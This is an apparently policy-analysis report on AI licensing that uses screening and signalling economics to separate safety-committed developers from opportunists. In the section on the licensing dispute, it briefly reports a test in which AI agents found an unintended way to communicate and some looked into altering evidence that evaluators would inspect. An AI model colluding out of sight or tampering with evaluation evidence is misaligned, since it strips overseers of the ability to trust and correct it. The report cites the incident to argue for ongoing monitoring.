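# Designing AI licences that separate safety-committed developers from opportunists

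## The problem a licence has to solve

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The authority grants it only to applicants who meet set conditions, and can revoke it if they later break those conditions. Doctors, banks and operators of nuclear reactors work under licences. Since 2023, some researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed licensing developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. They fear that such models could help people make biological weapons or carry out damaging cyberattacks, or could escape human control.

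An authority that licenses AI developers has the same difficulty as insurers and lenders in telling applicants apart. Safety work costs money and mostly happens inside the company, so a developer that plans to cut it back once licensed can submit the same application as one that plans to keep it up. In this report, a committed developer is one that would keep up safety work even when it is costly and nobody is watching, while an opportunist does the work only as far as somebody checks it or pays for it. These are modelling types of the kind economists use to reason about incentives, not verdicts on real companies. A licence that sorted developers would lead the committed to apply and the opportunists to stay out or reveal themselves.

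### Licences, registration, certificates and lawsuits

Registration is the lightest of the instruments similar to licensing. A developer puts its name and some facts on record so that the government can monitor the activity and respond if something goes wrong. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares registration to ticking a box, whereas a licence normally follows substantial review by officials. The names can mislead, since American pesticide "registration" depends on officials weighing costs and benefits and is therefore a licence in substance.

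Certification confirms that someone meets a standard but leaves everyone else free to do the work. Kleiner's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (2017) distinguishes it from licensing because it is voluntary. *Licensing, certification and registration*, in the trade magazine Cabling Installation & Maintenance, gives the example of accountancy, where anyone may keep accounts but only people who have met a state's standards may call themselves Certified Public Accountants. If the law reserves the work itself for certificate holders, the certificate is really a licence, as the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) points out.

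Under liability, developers don't need permission in advance, but they pay for harm after it happens if a court holds them responsible. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces much of the support for licensing to the worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to deal with only afterwards.

Whether a licence is compulsory matters for sorting developers. An observer may learn something from a developer's choice to seek an optional certificate, but applying for a compulsory licence may show only that the developer wants to stay in business. The application is informative only if some developers would rather not apply and would take an outside option instead, such as building smaller models, leaving the field or moving abroad.

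### Licensing a developer, a training run or a release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the choices that later proposals have mostly followed. An authority could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. It could also require a licence to develop the model. At either stage it could license the activity or the company that carries it out.

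They give several reasons for licensing development as well as release. Someone may steal or leak a model before its release. Companies use models internally and test them on small groups long before launch, which blurs the line between the two stages. A developer may never sell some models because it wants them for its own research. Smith adds computing hardware as a further stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

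*Certified Safe* (2024), the most detailed of the early schemes, bases its procedure on aircraft certification. A company planning a training run above a large computing threshold would first apply for a training authorisation by describing the model, estimating how its abilities will grow, and showing that agreed security measures are in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. Approval after those experiments would include conditions on how the company may deploy the model and what it must keep monitoring.

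A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in 2023 would instead have required dominant platform companies to get a licence to operate, and their top executives to certify compliance every year.

A release licence relies on an examination of the model before release, which gives evidence about that model at that time. A developer licence depends on how the company will behave over years, including with models it has not yet built, so the difference between committed developers and opportunists matters most there. It also matters for a release licence, because the company supplies most of the evidence.

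### What the regulator cannot see

The regulator does not know which type of developer is applying, and terms that suit both types may draw in the wrong ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. It also cannot watch everything a licence holder does afterwards, and a holder that bears only part of the harm its carelessness causes has reason to be careless, a problem known as moral hazard. In the newspaper column *The Economics of Regulating AI*, Fryer calls these problems hidden types and hidden actions, and recommends getting the terms that deal with types right before turning to actions.

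*Certified Safe* lists examples of possible hidden action under its scheme. A company might falsify or leave out test results, secretly use a model inside the firm, skip the required safeguards, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved.

These problems are mild when a regulator can test a product before sale and the product then stays the same, as the history of drug approval shows. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common strep medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug could go on sale. A toxicity test would have caught the poison whether or not the firm cared about safety, because the drug's contents were fixed. AI models are harder to assess in advance. Guha and colleagues note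 that developers update them often, that an update can change what they do, and that nobody knows the full range of uses when a general model is built. The regulator therefore has to rely more on the developer's later conduct, which depends on whether the developer is committed to safety or opportunistic.

### How terms can make types reveal themselves

Motor insurance is a simple example. Suppose a careful driver has a 5% chance of a claim in a year and a reckless one a 25% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It offers full cover, or a cheaper policy with a £1,000 excess (a deductible, in American usage), which means the driver pays the first £1,000 of any claim. The excess costs the careful driver £50 a year on average and the reckless driver £250. If the cheaper policy saves £150, then, leaving aside any dislike of risk, the careful driver does better with the excess and the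 reckless driver with full cover. The insurer can then tell them apart by the policy each chooses.

This is screening, in which the uninformed side sets terms that lead informed people to reveal their type through their choice. When different types choose differently, the outcome is called separating. Whether that happens here depends on the size of the saving. With a saving of £30 both drivers keep full cover, and with a saving of £300 both take the excess. In either case the insurer learns nothing, and the outcome is called pooling.

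In signalling, the party with private information acts first. A careful driver might install a device that records speed and braking and offer the data to the insurer unprompted. This works as a signal if a reckless driver would lose more than they gained by doing the same. A developer that invites outside auditors before any law requires it may also be signalling, though an opportunist that expects a lenient audit can do this too.

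A minimum standard that costs every developer the same cannot separate committed developers from opportunists if the licence is worth the same to both. Suppose the licence is worth $500 million. If the required paperwork and tests cost $20 million, both types apply, and if they cost $600 million, neither does. Separating them requires a condition that burdens the opportunist more. Unannounced inspection of internal test records might be one, since the committed developer keeps such records anyway, while the opportunist must either do work it had meant to skip or risk discovery. Economists call the general requirement the single-crossing condition, meaning that each extra unit of compliance costs the committed developer less than it costs the opportunist.

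A standard that both safety-committed developers and opportunists meet can still benefit the public if it makes opportunists run tests they would otherwise have skipped. But regulators can't tell from the licence which developers would run those tests unobserved, so it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of character and relax inspections.

### What "committed" can mean

A developer might keep up safety work for several reasons, and a licence designed to detect one of them may miss developers who have the others. One possible reason is that safety work costs the developer less because it already has the staff, tools and habits. This is the easiest reason to detect by imposing a compliance cost, but company size distorts the result. A rich opportunist can run a required test more cheaply than a small committed company that has to hire its first specialist.

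The developer may instead care more about harm to others. *Certified Safe* explains that an ordinary company tends to care too little because the risks of a failure fall on large populations, while the developer collects most of the reward for success. A committed developer counts some of that harm as its own loss, so it does more safety work even when the work costs it as much as it would cost an ordinary company.

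A safety-committed developer may also expect to be in business longer than an opportunist. A company that expects to be operating in ten years has a reason to protect its reputation and its licence, while one that will run out of money within months has much less reason, whatever its founders believe. Late rewards, or deposits that the authority returns after years of good conduct, would therefore appeal more to companies that expect to last.

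A developer's type can also change. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023; within days Altman was back and five of the six board members had gone. In 2024 the company was reported to be considering a structure that its non-profit board would not control. Both events show that the people and rules behind a company's promises can change while a licence is in force, though neither settles what type of developer OpenAI is. Some companies do not know their own type, as Fryer observes of start-ups still learning how their systems behave, so a menu of licence terms cannot draw that information out of them. An authority that sorted developers only once, at entry, would be relying on old information.

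### The dispute over licensing frontier AI

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. That summer, 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published *Frontier AI Regulation*. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies to deploy advanced general-purpose models and could audit those companies.

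Anderljung and colleagues base their case for government intervention on three features of frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread. For example, Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on public websites. Neither penalties nor the withdrawal of a licence can undo such a release, so permission is useful only if it is required beforehand. *Certified Safe* adds that a company that needs approval has a reason to produce and share evidence of safety.

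Anderljung and colleagues, though proponents of licensing, thought it was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They feared that licensing the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that regulators without enough expertise could come under the influence of the companies they oversee.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rejected licensing in June 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that detecting them by their use of computing power would take increasingly intrusive surveillance as training became cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then among the best openly available language models, had cost less than $1 million to train.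 They thought licensing would gain a few years at most, and would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so that thousands of applications shared the same model and the same security flaws.

*Certified Safe* concedes part of this. It notes that a small model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which was forty times its size, and that a fixed computing threshold might therefore cover more and more companies. It also reports that the most capable models cost over $100 million each to train in 2024, and that the price is rising. Both observations are right, since the most capable models are getting more expensive to train while any given ability is getting cheaper to reach. Licensing therefore looks feasible if the main danger comes from the newest models, but only temporarily so if it comes from a fixed ability, such as competent help with a weapon.

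Critics complain that licensing is unenforceable and that it shuts out competitors. Both can be true if small law-abiding developers obey the rules and the rest do not. The licence would then cause adverse selection by driving away some of the developers it ought to admit.

Other critics doubt that a regulator could write the conditions. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, a leading scholar of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Ezell found drug-style approval a weak fit for frontier AI, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and partly because the harms are deeply uncertain. Guha and colleagues raise a similar doubt about standards for models not designed for a particular task.

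In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay published by the advocacy group Committee for Justice in September 2026, Depp argues that no finite test can certify a changing system as safe, and that a government certificate would give false confidence and shelter large companies from competition. Depp cites a July test in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 found an unintended way to communicate, and some looked into altering the evidence that evaluators would inspect. The incident weakens the case for any licence that depends on a single examination before release. It has less force against continuing conditions on the developer, such as monitoring and access for outside investigators, and outside investigators documented much of what happened in July.

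American policy has not settled whether AI development should require a licence. A June 2026 executive order rules out reading its voluntary testing scheme as mandatory licensing (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026), while a bill in Congress would require permits for advanced AI work (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

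### Three ways a sorting licence can fail

Safety-committed developers and opportunists may both take the same licence. The authority's register then shows only which companies could afford to apply, and opportunists gain an official endorsement that customers, investors and courts may give more weight than it deserves.

A strict licence can drive opportunists to another jurisdiction that offers similar profits under lighter rules, where they would still build models whose effects cross borders. Committed developers may also leave if they fear losing ground to rivals who have moved. Choosing a jurisdiction to escape stricter rules is known as regulatory arbitrage.

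Much of the cost of complying with a licence is the same for a company of thirty people as for one of several thousand, so a licence expensive enough to deter a wealthy opportunist may be far too expensive for a small developer committed to safety.

The remedies conflict. A more demanding licence discourages some opportunists, but it also gives everyone more reason to leave and makes it harder for newcomers to enter. A more valuable licence keeps developers from leaving but also attracts opportunists. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. These would ease the burden on entrants, but a small opportunist could collect the money just as easily.

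## Theory: when a compliance cost sorts developers

A developer applies for a licence if the licence is worth more to it than the cost of meeting the conditions. Suppose the conditions cost a committed developer $40 million and an opportunist $100 million. The committed developer pays less because it already does much of the required work, and the risk of a penalty after an audit raises the opportunist's expected cost.

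If the licence is worth $70 million to each, the committed developer gains $30 million by applying, while the opportunist would lose $30 million and stays out. The regulator can then infer commitment from the register. If the licence is worth $150 million, both apply and the register reveals nothing about type. Below $40 million neither applies. The licence separates the two only when

cost to the committed developer < licence value < cost to the opportunist,

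which here means a licence value between $40 million and $100 million.

The licence would be worth only $30 million to a start-up that is just as committed but has few customers. The start-up would stay out, although it would have kept every rule, and the regulator could not tell its absence from an opportunist's.

A licence's value also depends on what the developer could earn without it. Suppose each developer would earn $150 million with the licence and $90 million by moving abroad without it. The licence is then worth $60 million to each, which covers the committed developer's compliance cost but not the opportunist's, so the committed developer applies and the opportunist moves abroad. If the opportunist could not move abroad, it would apply too.

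### How high to set the bar

Spence (1973) derived the same condition for education and wages in *Job Market Signaling*. In a simple version of the model, half the workers produce 1 unit, half produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make workers more productive, but employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of it, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* costs the less productive workers y* and the more productive ones y*/2. The less productive workers choose not to reach it if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers choose to reach it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly.

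Moving the bar from 1.1 to 1.9 does not improve the sorting. It only makes the more productive workers spend more. Likewise, if a licence is worth $70 million to an opportunist, conditions that would cost it $100 million are heavier than they need to be. If the regulator cuts every duty by 29%, the opportunist's cost falls to $71 million, which still keeps it out. The committed developer's cost falls to about $28 million, so the start-up with a licence value of $30 million now applies.

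A regulator, however, does not know the licence value exactly. If it turns out to be $75 million, the trimmed licence admits the opportunist. Extra burden therefore provides a margin for error at committed developers' expense.

A regulator may also find that no available burden is in the right range. Spence supposes that workers can buy education only in lumps of one unit or three. Three units would cost the more productive workers 1.5 for a gain of 1, and one unit costs too little to separate them from the less productive. A regulator that can choose only between a registration form and a two-year review may be in the same position.

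A requirement can last a long time even if it reveals nothing about those who meet it. In another version of Spence's model, employers assume that anyone without the qualification is less productive. If the qualification costs little enough, everybody gets it to avoid lower wages, and employers learn nothing from it. A licence could persist in the same way if customers refused to deal with unlicensed developers.

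Mistaken beliefs can also last, because an employer that never hires from a group never sees evidence that it was wrong about them. Spence shows that two equally able groups can face different bars indefinitely, one at 1.1 and the other at 1.9, while the workers who clear each bar seem to confirm it. A regulator could likewise keep asking more of start-ups than of established companies, because the start-ups it kept out would never build a record.

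### When the licence value moves out of range

AI companies' revenues have been growing fast, but a fixed compliance cost does not grow with them. If a licence worth $70 million rises in value by 50% a year, it is worth $105 million after one year and the opportunist applies. From then on, a $40 million cost keeps out only developers too small to recover it, so the licence sorts developers by size instead of commitment.

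The regulator could make the conditions more costly as licences become more valuable. If a licence is worth $150 million, the conditions must cost an opportunist more than $150 million to deter it. At the same ratio of costs, they will cost a committed developer more than $60 million. In general, a single set of conditions that deters the opportunist with the most valuable licence also shuts out every committed developer whose licence is worth less than 40% as much. If that opportunist values its licence at $1 billion, the conditions shut out committed developers that value theirs at less than $400 million.

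A burden that rises with the developer's own licence value would avoid this cut-off. If the conditions cost opportunists 110% of their licence value and committed developers 44%, the licence sorts firms of every size. But the regulator would have to estimate what each licence was worth to its holder, and much compliance work costs about the same whoever does it. The standard models help little here because they assume that people differ in only one respect, whereas developers differ in at least two, commitment and size. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) criticise this assumption, citing evidence from insurance that people's private information has several dimensions.

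A similar problem arises in international relations. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government can show good intentions by making a sacrifice that an aggressive government would refuse to make. But if AI brings enormous growth, a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial later, so an aggressive government could make it, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's intentions change after it has made the sacrifice.

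Companies change faster than most states, in both ownership and finances. A one-off cost at entry is the most exposed to these changes, because the developer pays it long before the licence reaches its full value. Patell and Guest expect more from costs that change later incentives than from costs that only convey information. For developers, that favours recurring duties, or deposits that the authority can keep after a breach.

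Voluntary certificates get their value from customers who pay more for certified products, and that value is more likely to be too low than too high. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two AI firms that can each offer a reliable model or a cheaper, faster one. The reliable firm can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it.

Suppose reliability is worth 10 to each user, 30% of users understand the certificate, and the reliable model's extra cost and delay amount to 4. Demand then reflects an average benefit of 3, which is less than 4, so the reliable firm wins less than half the market, although each user it serves is better off by 6. If building the reliable model also takes a large enough fixed investment, neither firm builds it, even where society would gain if one did.

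The firms in this model choose their quality and have no hidden type, so the model cannot show whether a certificate would separate committed developers from opportunists. It shows that an honest certificate can be worth too little for a committed developer to buy. Clearer certificates would be worth more because more users could act on them. The value of a compulsory licence does not depend on how many users can act on it, but because a licence is worth more than a certificate, it also attracts opportunists.

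### A menu of licences

A regulator could offer two licences instead of one, a light licence with few duties and narrow rights and a heavy licence with many duties and wide rights. If each unit of duty costs a committed developer $4 million and an opportunist $10 million, ten units cost them $40 million and $100 million, as before. The light licence requires two units and allows sales only to vetted business customers, while the heavy licence requires ten and allows release to the general public. A large developer values the narrow rights at $40 million and the wide rights at $100 million, and the start-up values them at $12 million and $30 million.

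| Developer | Gain from light licence ($m) | Gain from heavy licence ($m) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large committed developer | 40 − 8 = 32 | 100 − 40 = 60 | Heavy |
| Large opportunist | 40 − 20 = 20 | 100 − 100 = 0 | Light |
| Committed start-up | 12 − 8 = 4 | 30 − 40 = −10 | Light |

To separate the two large developers, the menu must meet two sets of conditions. The participation conditions require each developer to do at least as well with its intended licence as with none. Both developers meet this condition, since the committed developer gains $60 million and the opportunist gains $20 million. The incentive conditions require each developer to prefer its intended licence to the other. They also hold, because the committed developer would gain only $32 million from the other licence and the opportunist would gain nothing.

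The incentive conditions together put limits on the extra value of the wide rights, which is $60 million. It has to exceed the $32 million that the eight additional units of duty cost the committed developer, and it has to be less than the $80 million they cost the opportunist. That is possible only if extra duties cost the opportunist more, which is the single-crossing condition. If C_c(d) and C_o(d) are the costs of duty level d to the committed developer and the opportunist, it requires, for any heavier duty d₂ and lighter duty d₁,

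C_o(d₂) − C_o(d₁) > C_c(d₂) − C_c(d₁).

The single-crossing condition is named for a graph with duties on one axis and rights on the other. Each curve on the graph joins combinations that one type of developer finds equally attractive. Under the condition, any curve for one type crosses any curve for the other at most once.

The condition can fail. Suppose a large opportunist's compliance department produces template reports at $3 million a unit, while the committed developer spends $4 million a unit on tests that its researchers take seriously. The heavy licence's eight extra units then cost the opportunist $24 million and the committed developer $32 million. If wide rights add $60 million, both take the heavy licence. If the regulator narrows those rights until they add only $28 million, only the opportunist takes it and gets the widest permissions. Changing fees or rights cannot fix this,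 because any offer that draws the committed developer to the heavy licence also draws the opportunist, so the regulator has to change the content of the duties.

Equal cost advantages are not enough to separate the two types if opportunists value wide rights more than committed developers do, perhaps because they would launch without waiting for test results. In the original example, an opportunist that gained $90 million from wide rights would choose the heavy licence even though its extra duties would cost $80 million.

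A menu of licences has two advantages over a single licence. The opportunist stays where the regulator can watch it instead of moving abroad, and the committed start-up can enter. But the light licence covers both of them, so the regulator cannot conclude that a developer holding it is an opportunist. The regulator must also limit the light licence to rights it would accept an opportunist using.

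A licence may partly sort start-ups by their choices even though some do not know how committed they will prove to be. In the model in Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), drivers need not know their own risk well, as long as people with different risks differ in some trait that affects which policy they buy. Similarly, a start-up unsure of its future conduct may still know whether it already keeps careful test records, and choose a licence accordingly.

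### Why separation can be wasteful or unstable

Rothschild and Stiglitz examine a market in which many insurers compete for careful and reckless drivers. One policy for everyone cannot last, because a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower price that attracts only the careful drivers, leaving the original insurer with the reckless ones and a loss. The only possible stable outcome is a pair of policies. Reckless drivers buy full cover at a price that reflects their risk, and careful drivers buy partial cover, with the cover low enough that reckless drivers do not want it.

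Careful drivers would buy more insurance at a fair price but cannot. Reckless drivers do not benefit from this, since they pay what they would have paid if there were no careful drivers. If reckless drivers admitted that they were reckless, careful drivers would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

Committed developers would bear a loss under a separating licence because part of their burden exists only to deter imitators, so they may prefer not to be separated at all. In Spence's model, where buyers pay each seller according to its apparent type, the better type gains from separation only if the worse type's share of the market exceeds the better type's cost divided by the worse type's. With costs of 40 for committed developers and 100 for opportunists, opportunists would have to make up more than 40% of developers before committed ones gained. The public may want separation well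 below that share, since one opportunist could do great harm to people who never bought anything from it.

In licensing, the loss also depends on what the burden consists of. A test that finds a dangerous flaw produces something useful, while partial insurance produces nothing. But Spence warns that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest in it and it may stop working as a signal. Tests that also make a model sell better have this drawback, since opportunists will run them too.

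Even the pair of separate policies can be unstable. If there are few reckless drivers, a new insurer can profitably offer a single generous policy that both groups prefer. A rival can then draw the careful drivers away from it, so no set of policies is stable. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later let insurers and customers choose what to disclose about customers' policies, and found that a stable outcome always exists, even without single crossing. In that outcome, everyone buys a shared policy and only the reckless drivers buy extra cover. So a competitive market may not end in separation.

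The instability comes from rivals' offers. A single national authority with a compulsory licence has no rival within its borders, so it can keep a separating menu in place even when all developers would prefer something else. It loses that advantage if another jurisdiction offers a lighter licence, or if it lets several private bodies compete to issue certificates.

### Who gains from a high standard

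Instead of sorting developers, a regulator may set one minimum standard for all of them. When buyers cannot judge quality, the quality on offer can deteriorate. In the 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, Leland found that a minimum standard improves matters in some markets, though it is generally not the ideal remedy. If the profession sets the standard itself, the standard is likely to be too high. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the profession in Leland's model chooses the level that maximises its members' profits, and Leland thought certification would probably serve better even where licensing helps.

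The running example shows why AI companies might want an excessive standard. A large committed developer has a licence worth $150 million and pays $40 million to comply. Several committed start-ups, which value their licences at $50 million, also apply. If industry representatives on a standards committee raise the committed developers' cost to $55 million, the start-ups leave. If having fewer competitors then raises the value of the large developer's licence to $180 million, its net gain rises from $110 million to $125 million. A large opportunist would pay $137.5 million to meet the same standard and would still apply, so the higher standard removes only committed firms.

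In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed with Leland that hidden quality generally causes this problem and that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, but rejected the idea that hidden quality alone justifies licensing. Metzger found that the market need not supply too little quality if suppliers' opportunity costs fall instead of rising.

Licensing rules often require training. In *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986), better-trained professionals are less tempted to skimp on quality, so compulsory training eases the problem of hidden conduct. Customers who care a lot about quality gain at the expense of those who would rather have paid less. Licensing may raise the total gain to buyers and sellers when buyers cannot see how much sellers have invested. A comparable AI rule would require every licence holder to employ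 a qualified testing team. An opportunist already paying for the team could run each extra test at little cost, so it may test more, even though the licence does not distinguish it from a safety-committed developer. Customers who wanted a cheap model for harmless tasks would bear part of the cost.

Driving out bad sellers can hurt customers too. *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2019) models a profession in which some members sell a service they do not deliver. Under plausible assumptions, reducing the number of such sellers benefits producers but leaves customers worse off, because the remaining professionals face less competition. It is less clear that producers gain from licensing in practice. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated that workers bore 70% of the losses from American occupational licensing and consumers 30%.

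Berk and van Binsbergen's result applies only partly to AI. In their model, charlatans harm customers, who at least benefit from low prices while the charlatans remain in the market. An opportunistic AI developer may harm people who are not its customers, and lower prices do not compensate them. Their argument is therefore strongest for ordinary products and weakest for the catastrophic risks that led people to propose licensing frontier models.

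### Deliberate burdens as a filter

A burden can sort people even if it achieves nothing else. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, studied how governments can direct aid to people who need it when need is hard to observe. They used "ordeal" to mean a burden that applicants must bear to qualify and that has no other use. If one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10, an ordeal that takes 11 units from each of them will deter only the second.

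An ordeal of this kind selects whoever gains most from the prize. In welfare that may well be the neediest person, but in AI licensing it may be the opportunist, which expects large profits from launching quickly. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions have to be substantially harder on impostors than on the people the programme exists to help. A long wait for a licence would probably deter a company that is about to run out of money, but it would be just as hard on a committed start-up in the same position.

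Another of their arguments is more useful for choosing duties. People lose little from a small departure from what they would have done anyway, but an impostor loses much more from the same departure because it is already far from its preferred behaviour. In their worked example, the government pays a low earner and wants to stop a high earner from working less to collect the same payment. Capping recipients' earnings at 3.6 units, when the low earner would have earned 4.375, lets the government raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575 without attracting the high earner, which leaves the low earner better off despite the cap.

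Suppose a committed developer already spends ten weeks testing each new model and an opportunist would spend two. A rule requiring eleven weeks adds one week for the committed developer and nine for the opportunist. Duties that go slightly beyond what committed developers already do should therefore sort developers better than duties unrelated to their work. The rule must require real testing during those weeks, though, or the opportunist can simply wait them out at little expense.

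Evidence from welfare programmes shows that a burden can deter the wrong people. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied the closure of 118 US Social Security offices, which helped people apply for disability benefits but did not decide the medical merits of their cases. It compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. Closures cut applications by 10% and the number of people who went on to receive benefits by 16%, so the share of applications that succeeded fell by about 7% from its earlier level. A burden that screened well would have raised that share. The people most discouraged had moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

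Deshpande and Li put the social cost of the closures at 5.4 times the benefit, using the government's own standard of who deserves support. But if only the most severely disabled count as deserving, the closures did more good than harm. Deshpande and Li also explain why an ordeal can have the opposite of its intended effect. Nichols and Zeckhauser had in mind burdens, such as lost time, that weigh most on people with high earning power. A complicated form is hardest for people who are less able to deal with it, and they may be the people the programme is meant to help.

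Other experiments found that burdens helped. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Hanna, Alatas and colleagues, 2012) showed that theory could not settle the matter, because time spent applying costs a rich household more money but may be a greater hardship for a poor one. The paper then reported an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages. According to Deshpande and Li, the published results showed that making households apply in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, kept out more of the better-off and improved targeting.

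All this evidence concerns individuals, but companies can hire people to fill in forms, so complicated paperwork would screen developers mainly by wealth. Much of the burden in the American case was not deliberate. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices and only 4% to longer journeys. An understaffed AI licensing authority would also create a queue, and the richest developers would be best able to wait.

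## Theory: licences that depend on tests and audits

Paperwork and queues burden good and bad applicants alike. A test can put bad applicants at a disadvantage even if everyone pays the same for it, because an applicant whose model falls short will probably fail and lose what it paid.

However, a test sorts applicants only by the quality of their model, and an opportunist may have a sound one. To sort them by conduct, a regulator also needs audits to see what happens inside the company.

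### Why a pass mark alone invites bad applicants

Suppose a test costs $10 million and 5% of the models that ought to fail pass by luck. An applicant that knows its model ought to fail pays $10 million for a 5% chance of a licence, so it enters once the licence is worth more than $200 million. It stays out only if

false pass rate × licence value ≤ cost of the test.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, work through the same case for drugs, using a trial that effective drugs pass 80% of the time. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If it brings $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. With 20 useless candidates for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless, even though only 5% of useless drugs pass the trial.

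Cutting the false pass rate to 0.5% would make the useless drug unprofitable on average again, but effective drugs would also fail more often. If trial results follow a normal distribution, a trial of the same size would pass only about 46% of effective drugs instead of 80%. Restoring the 80% would take a trial almost twice as large.

Tests of AI models may be much cheaper than clinical trials, which would make them less effective at deterring developers of bad models from applying. If a test costs $1 million and the licence is worth $1 billion, the test deters these developers only if it passes no more than one bad model in 1,000. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the 5% pass rate for bad models and require a deposit of about $52 million, which applicants would forfeit if they failed. A developer whose sound model had an 80% chance of passing would lose about $10 million of the deposit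 on average. A large developer could afford this, but a start-up might be unable to raise the deposit.

### Rewards that rise with the evidence

Bates and colleagues replace the pass mark with a statistical contract. The regulator publishes a menu of licence functions. Each function f states, for every possible test result Z, the most that the applicant may then earn from its product. The applicant chooses a function, pays the cost C of the test, and receives a licence capped at f(Z). The regulator puts a function on the menu only if an applicant that ought to fail would expect to get back no more than it paid:

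E[f(Z)] ≤ C for every product that falls short of the standard.

Suppose the test costs $10 million and has three possible results.

| Test result | Cap on earnings ($m) | Chance for a bad model | Chance for a good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0 | 90% | 20% |
| Pass | 50 | 8% | 30% |
| Strong pass | 250 | 2% | 50% |

The bad model's developer expects a cap of $9 million, so it would lose $1 million on average by applying. The good model's developer expects a cap of $140 million and would gain $130 million on average.

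Dividing f(Z) by C gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the applicant ought to fail. The strong pass in the table has an e-value of 25. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) gives a rule for converting a p-value P, the chance that a bad product would do at least this well, into a cap of C/(2√P). With a $10 million test, a p-value of 1% earns a cap of $50 million and a p-value of 0.01% earns $500 million, while a bad applicant's expected reward is still exactly $10 million. A cap proportional to 1/P would make that expected reward infinite.

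The regulator does not need to know what the licence is worth to each applicant. If the menu contains every function that meets the condition, an applicant that could earn at most R does best by choosing an all-or-nothing licence with a false pass rate of C/R. If the test costs $10 million, a developer with a $1 billion market chooses a 1% false pass rate, and one with a $100 million market chooses 10%. A small entrant therefore faces an easier test than it would under a uniform 5% rate, but bluffing remains unprofitable. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator that does not know how many applicants are bad does best against the worst possible mix by offering only functions that meet the condition.

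The contract fits AI less well than drugs because it works by capping earnings, and a developer can gain from a model without selling it, such as by using it in its own research. Harm may not follow earnings either, since a developer that publishes a model's weights for free may earn little even if the release does great damage. An AI version would probably have to cap users or permitted uses instead of revenue.

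The deterrent works on applicants that maximise expected profit or dislike risk. A company close to bankruptcy may take a losing bet anyway.

### What the drug calculation found

Bates and colleagues asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration's rules would deter a company that knew its drug was a placebo. They simplified the agency's practice into three standards and assumed that the final trials would cost $50 million. The table gives the company's expected profit from seeking approval.

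| Standard for approval | Chance a placebo passes | Profit if approved: $1bn | $10bn | $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| One trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| One significant trial out of two | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The usual two-trial standard deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs. The loosest standard does not deter it for a drug worth $10 billion. That standard is looser than the agency's normal practice, but the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one statistically significant trial and one nonsignificant trial. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which discourage bluffing.

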